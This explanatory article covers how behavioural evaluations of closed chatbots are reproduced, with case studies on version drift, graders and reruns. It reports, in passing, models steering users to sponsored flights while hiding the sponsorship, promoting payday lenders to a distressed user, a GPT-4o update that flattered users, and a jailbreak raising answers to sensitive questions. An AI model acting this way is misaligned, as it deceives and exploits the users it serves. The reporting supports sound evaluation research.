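# Reproducing behavioural evaluations of closed commercial language models

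## What is a behavioural evaluation of a closed model, and what counts as reproducing one?

A behavioural evaluation of a language model is a test that gives the model inputs and scores its outputs, without examining its internal workings. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from language models. Researchers, journalists and these companies run behavioural evaluations to learn how the chatbots act, such as whether they refuse a dangerous request or stick to a correct answer when the user objects. A stress test is a behavioural evaluation that uses deliberately difficult conditions to find where the model's behaviour fails.

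The best-known chatbots run on closed models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a company's app or programming interface, without access to its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of an open-weight model, keep a copy and run the same model years later. The company behind a closed model decides what surrounds it, when to change it and when to switch it off, so anyone checking a published result can only test whatever the company is serving at the time.

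In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union followed in July with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). That guidance mostly concerns capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can do a task. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as whether a chatbot holds to a right answer under pressure. Someone testing capability may reword the question until the model does its best. A repeat of a propensity evaluation should follow the original's wording more closely, because the wording is part of the situation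 under study.

### From a typed question to a percentage

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe chatbots as answering questions through a hidden procedure, which may involve more than one language model and several components that are not language models.

The procedure begins when the company's software puts a system prompt in front of the question. This prompt gives the model standing instructions about how to behave, and the user normally never sees it. Anthropic is unusual in publishing part of the text, in *System prompts*. Its Claude apps start every conversation with such a prompt, which Anthropic revises from time to time. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some of the chats that have web search turned off. Software may also add search results or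 notes from the user's earlier conversations.

Anthropic's revisions do not apply to its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. Researchers often prefer an API to the app because a script can send thousands of questions and set options that the app hides. But the app and the API are different products, so a percentage measured on one is weak evidence about the other. In its catalogue *All models*, OpenAI lists the models used in ChatGPT separately and recommends against using them through the API.

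The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5. At zero the software should always pick "yes", although hosted models can still vary their answers at that setting. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could set the temperature through the API but not on the website. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't allow a custom temperature even through the API (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Many current models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer,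 and the API may let the tester choose how much.

Filters can then block or alter the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities as Fable 5 but not its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for risky content. A test of refusals could give quite different percentages for the two models, and the classifiers might account for the whole difference.

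Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Outsiders see only what the whole system returns, so they cannot tell how much of it to credit to the language model. A chatbot with a calculator attached does better at arithmetic than its model would alone, and a tester who counts right answers is measuring the model and the calculator together. That may be the right thing to measure for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the model.

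A model's name also may not identify a fixed system. A snapshot is a dated, supposedly fixed version of a model; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version". An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, so two testers who used that name a week before and a week after an update tested different systems. Testers cannot always tell from a name whether it refers to a snapshot or is an alias. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra only under an undated name. Anthropic's newer names are also undated, but in *Model IDs and versioning* the company promises that the model behind each one stays constant. Outsiders have limited means of checking whether such promises hold.

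A grader then scores the response. The grader can be a person, a program that applies a fixed rule, or a second language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. Each scored response or conversation is one trial. A test usually has many items, meaning separate questions or scenarios, and several trials of each. The metric is the rule for calculating the reported number, such as a percentage, from the scored trials, including what goes into the denominator.

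The company controls most of what happens up to the response, and the testers control the questions, the grading and the arithmetic. Testers can publish their own part in full, but for the company's part they can record only the name of the system, the settings they chose and the date.

### Reproduction and replication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, and its definitions are a common reference point. A result is reproduced when a different team obtains it "with stated precision" over multiple trials, using the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. In computing, this means that the team uses the original authors' artifacts (their code, data and other digital materials). A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with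 a different measuring system, which in computing means artifacts the team has developed completely independently.

ACM swapped the meanings of these two words in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. ACM did not change the badges on earlier papers, so those badges still use the old meanings. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* also defines a weaker standard, repeatability, which requires only that researchers can reliably repeat their own result.

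A repeat of an evaluation on a closed model often fits neither of the two main definitions, reproduction and replication. Suppose a second team obtains the original prompts and scripts and runs them on the same chatbot eight months later. This is not replication in ACM's sense, because the second team used the original artifacts. But the first team could not share the chatbot itself, and the second team cannot confirm that it is the same system under the same conditions, as reproduction requires. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, when they repeated studies that had used OpenAI's models. The models had changed and some of the published materials were imperfect, so the work fit neither definition, and they decided to use the two words interchangeably.

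That solution is reasonable, but it obscures a useful distinction. Here, a reproduction repeats a study with its own materials and procedure, as closely as the available system allows. A replication tests the same claim with new materials, models or procedure. The second team above attempted a reproduction. If it had written new scenarios, or given the old ones to another company's chatbot, it would have attempted a replication. Both terms describe what a team tried to do, regardless of the result.

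Sometimes the original model is no longer available. OpenAI has shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the subjects of many published tests, so nobody outside the company can query either, and only the data the testers saved remains. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, plans for this by making its saved measurements the reference for checking its numbers, and its protocol and code the reference for repeating the study on new models. A reader with the saved answers can grade them again and redo the calculations without access to the model, but cannot learn from them whether the model would answer the same way again.

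### An invented example

In an invented example, a research group reports that a chatbot "gave up a correct answer under pressure in 40% of conversations". The group used six scenarios in which a user asks a question, the chatbot answers correctly, and the user then pushes back. The group ran each scenario five times, for a total of 30 conversations, and counted 12 failures.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
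|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Failures | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

A stranger who sets out to check this report could be after any of three things, and they can come apart.

One way to reproduce an evaluation is to get the same number. The stranger repeats the 30 conversations and hopes to get 40% or close to it. This requires a rule for how close is close enough, preferably fixed in advance. Angermeir and colleagues ran each study's code several times, calculated a 95% interval from their own results, and checked whether the published figure fell inside it. They also quote a study that describes exact replication as unlikely but predicts that "similar results should be obtainable". That prediction is hard to prove wrong without a statement of what would count as dissimilar.

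The stranger may care only about the direction of an effect, which requires a comparison that the invented 40% lacks. If the group had also run the six scenarios without pushback and found the chatbot dropping its answer in 10% of them, the effect would be that it fails more often under pushback. A stranger who then found 20% with pushback and 5% without would have confirmed that effect without matching either number. For many practical questions, confirming the direction is more useful than matching the numbers, since the direction may well stay the same when a new version changes every percentage.

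One can also try to reproduce the conclusion, meaning whatever the group or its readers took the number to show. Some conclusions require much more than others. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, which shows that something can happen at all. If the group concluded only that this chatbot can abandon a correct answer, one authentic saved conversation proves it, whatever later runs show. For measuring how a model behaves or comparing it with another, they consider a closed model adequate only in principle, because its versions would first have to be stable and, for comparisons, outsiders would also need to be able to separate the model from the system around it. Explaining why the chatbot gives way requires still more. Reproducing the number also doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right, since a stranger who reuses a faulty grader may get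 40% again by repeating the original mistake.

Whichever of these the stranger wants, the published sentence is far too little to work from. A proper attempt would need the following:

- The system and the date. Which company's chatbot was it, did the group use the app or the API, what exact model name did it select, and on which days did the conversations take place?
- The prompts and settings. The stranger needs every word of the six scenarios and of the messages that applied the pressure, any system prompt the group wrote, and the temperature and reasoning settings where the product offered a choice. It also matters whether web search and memory were on.
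- The metric. What counted as giving up an answer, and which conversations went into the denominator?
- The load, meaning how much the test demanded of the model at once: how many rounds of pushback, how much text, how many instructions or tasks side by side. (Server load is a separate thing, the number of users' requests that the provider's machines are processing at the time.)
- The sample. Where did the six scenarios come from, why did the group run each of them five times, and did it throw any runs away?
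- The grader. Who or what decided that a conversation was a failure, with what instructions, and did anyone check those decisions?

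## How often have published results been reproduced?

The nearest thing to a systematic count comes from software engineering, where researchers test how well language models write, translate and check computer code. Angermeir and colleagues began with 85 papers reporting experiments with language models, drawn from two leading 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of the 18 were usable. Angermeir and colleagues partly reproduced the results of two of the five and could not reproduce those of the other three.

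These papers mostly measured capability, so they are weak evidence about how chatbots behave under pressure. But a behavioural test also depends on a hosted model, prompts, scripts and a scoring rule, so its results can fail to reproduce for the same reasons.

### Rerunning five studies

Five of the researchers divided up the 18 studies and tried to run them from the published materials alone. They did not ask the original authors for help, because that might have biased the results. If they got a study to run, they packaged it with the software it needed, and a colleague reviewed their changes. They then ran it up to 30 times, with a limit of about $500 in OpenAI charges. That limit affected only the code translation study, where each run cost about $30, so the team repeated part of it 15 times. Thirty runs of any other study cost $40 or less.

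The team used a Bayesian bootstrap to calculate the 95% interval in which a published number had to fall. It gives the observed runs random weights, calculates the percentiles, repeats this 10,000 times with new weights, and averages the results. The table gives one number from each study.

| Task | What the number measures | Published | Interval from reruns | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
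| Translating code | Successful translations from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | Quality score for summaries of PHP code | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns | Patterns equivalent to the correct one, first attempt | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | Precision (share of flagged code that was really flawed) | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
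| Parsing computer logs | Accuracy score on Mac logs | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | Partly reproduced |

The translation study had the largest gap. It reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the best of the 15 reruns reached 56%. For Go programs, the published success rate was 85.5%, and the reruns reached between 50% and 55%.

### What "not reproduced" means here

The team had to choose a model snapshot for four of the five studies. Three papers did not specify one. The paper on search patterns named a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the team ran a later version. A mismatch in any of these four studies could therefore come from a difference in snapshot, and nobody can tell how much of it does. The team also had to build its own environment for running the translated programs and guess how to switch on the method that the summarisation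 study was testing.

The interval test is easier to pass when the reruns vary more. Precision in the security study's reruns ranged from 50% to 82%, so almost any plausible number would have passed. The log-parsing scores hardly varied, so a published score could miss by 0.015 and fail. Of that study's 32 scores, 25 fell inside their 95% intervals, whereas only one or two would be expected to fall outside by chance if nothing had changed.

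The studies would also rank differently if judged by whether their trends held rather than by whether their numbers matched. In the study of search patterns, 21 of the 26 published values fell outside their intervals, but the reruns showed the same trends, such as better results when the model had more attempts. The summarisation study did worse by this standard. Its proposed method of adding information to prompts beat the simpler baseline only for Java in the reruns, and lost to it for Python and PHP. This is a more serious failure than a shifted percentage, because the method's advantage over the baseline was the reason to use it.

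"Not reproduced" here means that the published materials, run on a model that OpenAI still offered, no longer gave the published numbers. It doesn't mean that the original authors made a mistake. Angermeir and colleagues argue that the result is still worrying. The translation and summarisation results show that scores can fall with newer models, so readers can't treat an old percentage as a minimum. And if findings stop holding within about a year, later research cannot build on them.

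### Missing files and retired models

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to the models being closed. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified the model only by a phrase such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature setting. Among the 18 studies that had looked usable, missing pieces affected six, unspecified versions of supporting software affected six, and ordinary coding errors affected five.

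Retired models also affected five studies, and this was the only obstacle specific to commercial models. It accounted for a small share of the problems but is harder to fix than the others. With enough time, other researchers can rewrite a missing script, but they cannot restore a retired model, including one used as the grader. The problem also extends beyond software engineering. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines how many biomedical papers rely on models that companies retired before or soon after publication.

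ACM's badges were a poor guide to which studies would run. Its "reusable" badge requires complete, working and well-documented materials. Angermeir and colleagues counted 16 papers with this badge, and about a year later eight of them did not meet its terms: four had incomplete materials, three did not work and one lacked adequate instructions. The team could not tell whether the reviewers had been too lenient or the materials had decayed. But most of the materials had not changed since the conferences, so the missing files were probably missing when the reviewers looked. The code that did not work may have worked then and stopped when the software it depends on changed.

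### Five claims about prompting

An older project came closer to testing behaviour. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (June 2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested five published claims about how the wording of a prompt affects a model's reasoning. They took 150 questions from each of five collections and checked by hand that all 750 were free of errors. They then put each question, with and without the change in wording, to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of the open-weight Llama 3.

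- Adding "Let's think step by step" had improved accuracy by an average of about 36% in the original study. In the new test the average improvement was zero.
- Telling the model that it was an expert had produced better answers, according to its proponents. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant.
- Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated was supposed to matter because models gave worse answers to people who seemed unable to check them. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either description, again not significantly.
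- Adding an emotional remark, such as "This is very important to my career", had a headline improvement of 115%, which Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated from the original data as a few per cent. They found a non-significant 1%.
- Repeating the question had raised accuracy by two or three per cent. It helped both Llama 3 models significantly, but none of the closed models.

Testing with new questions and newer models shows whether a finding generalises, so the original finding could still be true even if it doesn't reproduce. Vaugrante and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call their work replication, but they suspect that asking for step-by-step reasoning did help the older models in the original study, and that newer models reason this way without being asked. If so, the original effect was real and the advice has since gone out of date. The test of educated and uneducated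 users differed more from its original, because it used reasoning problems instead of questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods.

The reply is weaker for repeating the question, because the original tests also included GPT-3.5. But here the new test was probably too small to rule out a small benefit. If a model gets about 80% of questions right, comparing two sets of 750 answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The test would usually miss a real improvement of two or three points in any one model, but it would detect one anywhere near 36%. It is therefore much better evidence against a large benefit from step-by-step prompting on these six models than against a small benefit from repetition.

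The project does show that people who copied these techniques into their prompts in 2024 could not count on the advertised gains. That matters in practice, but it is evidence about the advice, not about the experiments behind it.

### A sponsored flight to Mumbai

A 2026 reproduction tested behaviour closer to what worries users. Wu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they were travel assistants for a booking site with sponsors. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran the test on two of the 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their account lacked access to the two newer OpenAI models in the original study, and they chose to leave out other companies'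 models.

They first rebuilt the experiment from the published description and, without any error message, got badly wrong numbers that a less careful team could have published as a failure to reproduce. Their software allowed the LLM judge only 64 tokens. One of the judges they tried used all of these on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every trial as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original implied about 65%. Some models also put their answers in a different field from the one the software read, so it stored blank replies. In a second experiment, on whether models hide the sponsorship from users, the judge's input included the model's private reasoning, and the judge counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original.

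With the faults fixed, GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved much as before. In a version that varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, the fitted baseline chance of recommending the sponsored flight was about 69%, compared with 70% in the original. Maier and colleagues describe the difference as four or five percentage points, but the coefficients they compare, 0.81 and 0.86, are log-odds, and the difference in probability is about one point. The effects were also in the same direction as before. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the recommendation rate by almost 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed it.

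GPT-4o's result did not match the original. It recommended the sponsored flight in 45 of 100 trials, while the original figures imply about 71%. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, since the margin of error on 100 trials is about ten points. Part of the gap may arise because the 45% is a simple count and the 71% comes from a regression, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo the simple count was only about eight points below the regression figure. Maier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the name "gpt-4o" had come to refer to a different version with more safety training. This is plausible, but they could not run the earlier version to check.

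The choice of judge could change the result by nearly as much. When three LLM judges scored the same 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The team used GPT-4o as the judge for its main results because Wu and colleagues had done so. If the model behind the name GPT-4o did change, the judge may have changed along with the model under test. However, the close match on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests the judge's scoring had not changed much.

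The ten open-weight models were new to the experiment, so testing them was a replication, and the results supported the original conclusion. On average, these models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials. All ten recommended it more often to richer users, as the original models had on average. In another experiment, both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 100 of their trials. The scoring rule was crude because it counted any reply that named a listed lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. The team read 30 replies and judged that the rule rarely inflated the count.

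### Other recent attempts

Some results have been reproduced without much trouble. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake. Each month they decide privately how many fish to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to a limit, but if too few are left, the stock collapses for good. In both studies, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept the stock from collapsing for all 12 months, while GPT-3.5 emptied the lake in the first. The five open-weight models they retested also failed both times. GPT-3.5 lasted the full year in both studies when the prompt included a sentence about what would happen if everyone overfished.

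The team ran each setup only three times and used one of the original's three scenarios. That was enough because the outcome was pass or fail and the models were far from the borderline. A percentage would have been much harder to match. The team then invented a scenario with the same mathematics, in which housemates must clear away rubbish, and most of the models that had failed at fishing passed. The original result is reproducible, but the conclusion that only the largest models can sustain cooperation seems to depend on the story.

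*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, another study from 2024, has six copies of a model negotiate over a building project. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4. They had to infer some of the prompts because the original authors had not released them in usable form. They report that their results agree with the original, including its finding that leaving out certain reasoning steps helps. But they ran only ten negotiations per setup, and the best prompt succeeded in eight while most of the others succeeded in seven. They also found that a single model that exchanged no messages with the others could often do about as well, which casts doubt on whether the test measures negotiation.

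The outcome was more mixed for a puzzle test from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), which made puzzles larger until reasoning models failed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs and takes at least 255 moves with eight disks. Critics objected that the models might be able to solve the puzzle but lack the room to write out the answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gave the puzzle to a different closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer cannot be the whole explanation.

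The other disputed puzzle was about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Some of Apple's versions had no solution because the boat was too small for the number of pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini could get 100 pairs across in a larger boat. Their test corrects Apple's error but doesn't explain all of the original failures. *The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. The two sets of results can't be compared precisely, because Apple's paper did not give exact success rates and the second team estimated them from its graphs.

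A reproduced result can also turn out to mean something different from what it first seemed to. Several studies had found that chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the lean on more than one questionnaire, then changed only who appeared to be asking. It concludes that such audits pick up sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. If so, the earlier percentages were correct, but they partly reflect how a model responds to the sort of person who runs a political audit.

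### Why there is no general failure rate

These results are hard to summarise as one percentage, because even the software engineering project supports several. It fully reproduced none of five studies and partially reproduced two. Counting partial reproductions gives a rate of 40%, while dividing those two by all 69 papers that used OpenAI's models gives 3%, a figure that mostly reflects missing files. The sample of five is also tiny. If the five studies had been drawn at random, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

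Angermeir and colleagues did not sample studies at random. They considered only papers that used one company's models and appeared at two conferences in a single year, and from one of those conferences they took only papers with badges. They could rerun only the studies that had shared working code, which may differ from the rest in other ways. A larger review, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), covers 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, but it examines researchers' reproducibility practices, and good practices do not guarantee that a rerun will produce the same results.

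In the other attempts, researchers chose for themselves which results to repeat. They tend to choose results that are well known or disputed, such as Apple's puzzles or the stress test of ChatGPT Health discussed later. Cost also limits what they repeat, and Curvo and colleagues left out the Claude models for this reason. Studies of models that are no longer available cannot be repeated, though they might have had the highest failure rate.

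Finally, the teams defined success differently. Curvo and colleagues looked for the same passes and failures, while Vaugrante and colleagues looked for statistically significant improvements. The flight test could count as a successful reproduction for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for the claim that models favour sponsors more when the user is rich, but as a failure to reproduce GPT-4o's percentage.

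## Is the system that was tested still the one being tested?

When Maier and colleagues could not match GPT-4o's earlier result on sponsored flights, they suspected that the name "gpt-4o" now referred to a different version. Anyone repeating a test on a closed model faces the same doubt, both about the model and about every other part of the system that shapes the answer.

### What can change behind a name

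| What can change | Would an outsider notice? | Can a tester hold it constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only from an announcement or a change in behaviour | By choosing a snapshot, as long as the company keeps it available and unchanged |
| The version behind an alias | Often, from the company's changelog or the version name in the API's response | Yes, by using a snapshot instead, if one exists |
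| System prompt | Rarely, unless the company publishes it | Largely, on an API; not in an app |
| Filters | Only when one visibly blocks an answer | No |
| Routing between models | Sometimes, if the app shows which model answered | Usually, on an API; in an app, only if users can pick the model |
| Web search | Partly, from the sources in the answer | A tester can often switch search off, but cannot freeze the web |
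| Memory | Partly, if the app shows what it has saved | Yes, by switching it off or opening a new account |
| Default reasoning effort | Usually, from the documentation | Yes, where the tester can set the level |
| Serving software (the programs that run the model on the company's machines) | Almost never | No |

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an unintended change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. After an update on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later OpenAI revised the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. Anyone who tested GPT-4o for flattery every day that week could have tested three systems under one name: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a revised system prompt. OpenAI's checks before the release had missed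 the problem. Automated tests and a small user trial gave good results, and although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in how it ran its models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests in early August 2025 and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

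If someone had tested Sonnet 4 with 30 conversations in early August, probably none would have gone to the wrong servers. In the worst hour that month, about five would have. Errors were also unevenly spread among users, because the software tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so one tester could have had many bad answers and another none. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. Users could not have detected the problem from the model's name, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting.

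Apps can also switch between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT, a program that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. The router chose partly by the question's difficulty and by phrases such as "think hard about this", and OpenAI kept training it after launch. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models. A tester who pasted in a long list of questions could therefore have tested one model on the first part and a smaller one on the rest.

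Testers can avoid some of these problems by setting every option themselves. Through the API, GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level by default, while its successor, GPT-5.1, did no reasoning by default. A tester who replaced one name with the other in a script and left the reasoning level blank would have changed both the model and the amount of reasoning. Memory is also easy to control, and doing so is worthwhile because OpenAI found that users' saved memories made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases.

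Outside testers can't control a model's filters or serving software, and at most they can detect that something has changed. In 2023 OpenAI began returning a short code called the "system fingerprint" with API responses, which changes when the company alters its server configuration. Testers can't tell from the code what the company altered or whether it affected the answers. They can also ask a model the same questions at intervals and check whether its answers shift, a method discussed further under ways to make results easier to reproduce.

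### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over a version change began in July 2023, when many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had deteriorated since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. In one test, they asked the models whether numbers such as 17077 were prime and told them to think step by step. In the July version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 of these questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

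The paper spread quickly as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the default guess had changed. GPT-3.5's default guess had changed in the opposite direction.

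Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test set for the 1 August version of their paper. On the full set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version of the model labelled almost 99% of the numbers composite, which gives an accuracy of about 50% when half of them are composite.

But a March version that called almost everything prime should also have scored about 50%, and it scored 84%. This is probably because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, then to reach 84% overall it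 must have got about 70% of the composites right, close to the share that can be identified from the last digit.

The published answers fit this explanation. The March version rejected 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5. For 19997, it listed the primes it needed to try and then stated that none divided the number, without showing any divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor called all four models "equally awful" at the task, which seems fair for hard numbers but too harsh for easy ones.

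The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its steps, even though the prompt still asked for them. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and Narayanan and Kapoor got the same result. Asking for steps had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but it made almost no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a chatbot's capabilities come mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which a company doesn't repeat for an existing model. Companies regularly redo the cheaper fine-tuning that follows, which shapes how the chatbot behaves. We should therefore expect behaviour to vary a good deal between versions while capabilities stay much the same. This is a good reason not to read the prime-number result as a loss of ability. But a shift in behaviour can change a measured percentage as much as a loss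 of ability can, so it can still make a behavioural evaluation hard to reproduce. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem for users, whose carefully tuned prompts may stop working whether behaviour or capabilities have changed.

The two sides also disagreed about code. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and reported that the share of GPT-4's answers that were "directly executable" fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this measured only whether the code would run, not whether it was correct. They were mistaken, although the label could be read that way. Even in the July version, an answer counted only if LeetCode's automatic judge accepted it, and the judge tests whether a program gives correct results.

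Narayanan and Kapoor were nevertheless right that the fall did not show a loss of programming skill. The June version wrapped its code in punctuation marks that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the judge rejected the whole answer because of them. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, according to the August version of their paper. The same answers therefore show a fall of 42 percentage points or a rise of 18, depending on whether the extra text is removed. With only 50 problems, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall is much too large for that. Chen and colleagues still regard the fall as a real problem, because the prompt had asked for code only and the extra marks would break any software that ran the answers automatically. That is a reasonable concern, but it is about the model's ability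 to follow instructions rather than its programming skill.

Some of the confusion arises because the paper was revised but kept its title. Narayanan and Kapoor were criticising the July version, which had four tasks, while the August version has eight. Anyone who opens the August version finds 1,000 numbers, half of them composite, and could easily conclude that they had misread the paper. They described the prime numbers in the July version correctly, but neither version supports their description of the code.

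The August version also has results that matter more for behavioural evaluations than prime numbers do:

- GPT-4 answered 97.6% of questions from an opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions.
- It gave direct answers to 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that tries to talk the model out of its restrictions, the rate fell from 78% to 31%.
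- GPT-3.5 went the other way on the sensitive questions, from 2% to 8%.
- On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of its earlier mistakes had disappeared and new ones had replaced them.

Random variation between runs can't explain shifts of this size. When Chen and colleagues ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8% of its answers differed between the two runs, and for the June version 7.0% did. From the March version to the June version, 27% of the answers changed.

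Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different and offered side by side, so this isn't evidence that a snapshot changed after its release. Their results show how much a model's behaviour can change in three months. Someone who uses an alias could face a change that large without noticing that the company has pointed the alias to a new version.

### Voting questions in an app and through an API

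A recent test of election information raised a different doubt, about whether the testers had used the same product as the public. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

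Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. She judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

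NPR covered the test in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web.

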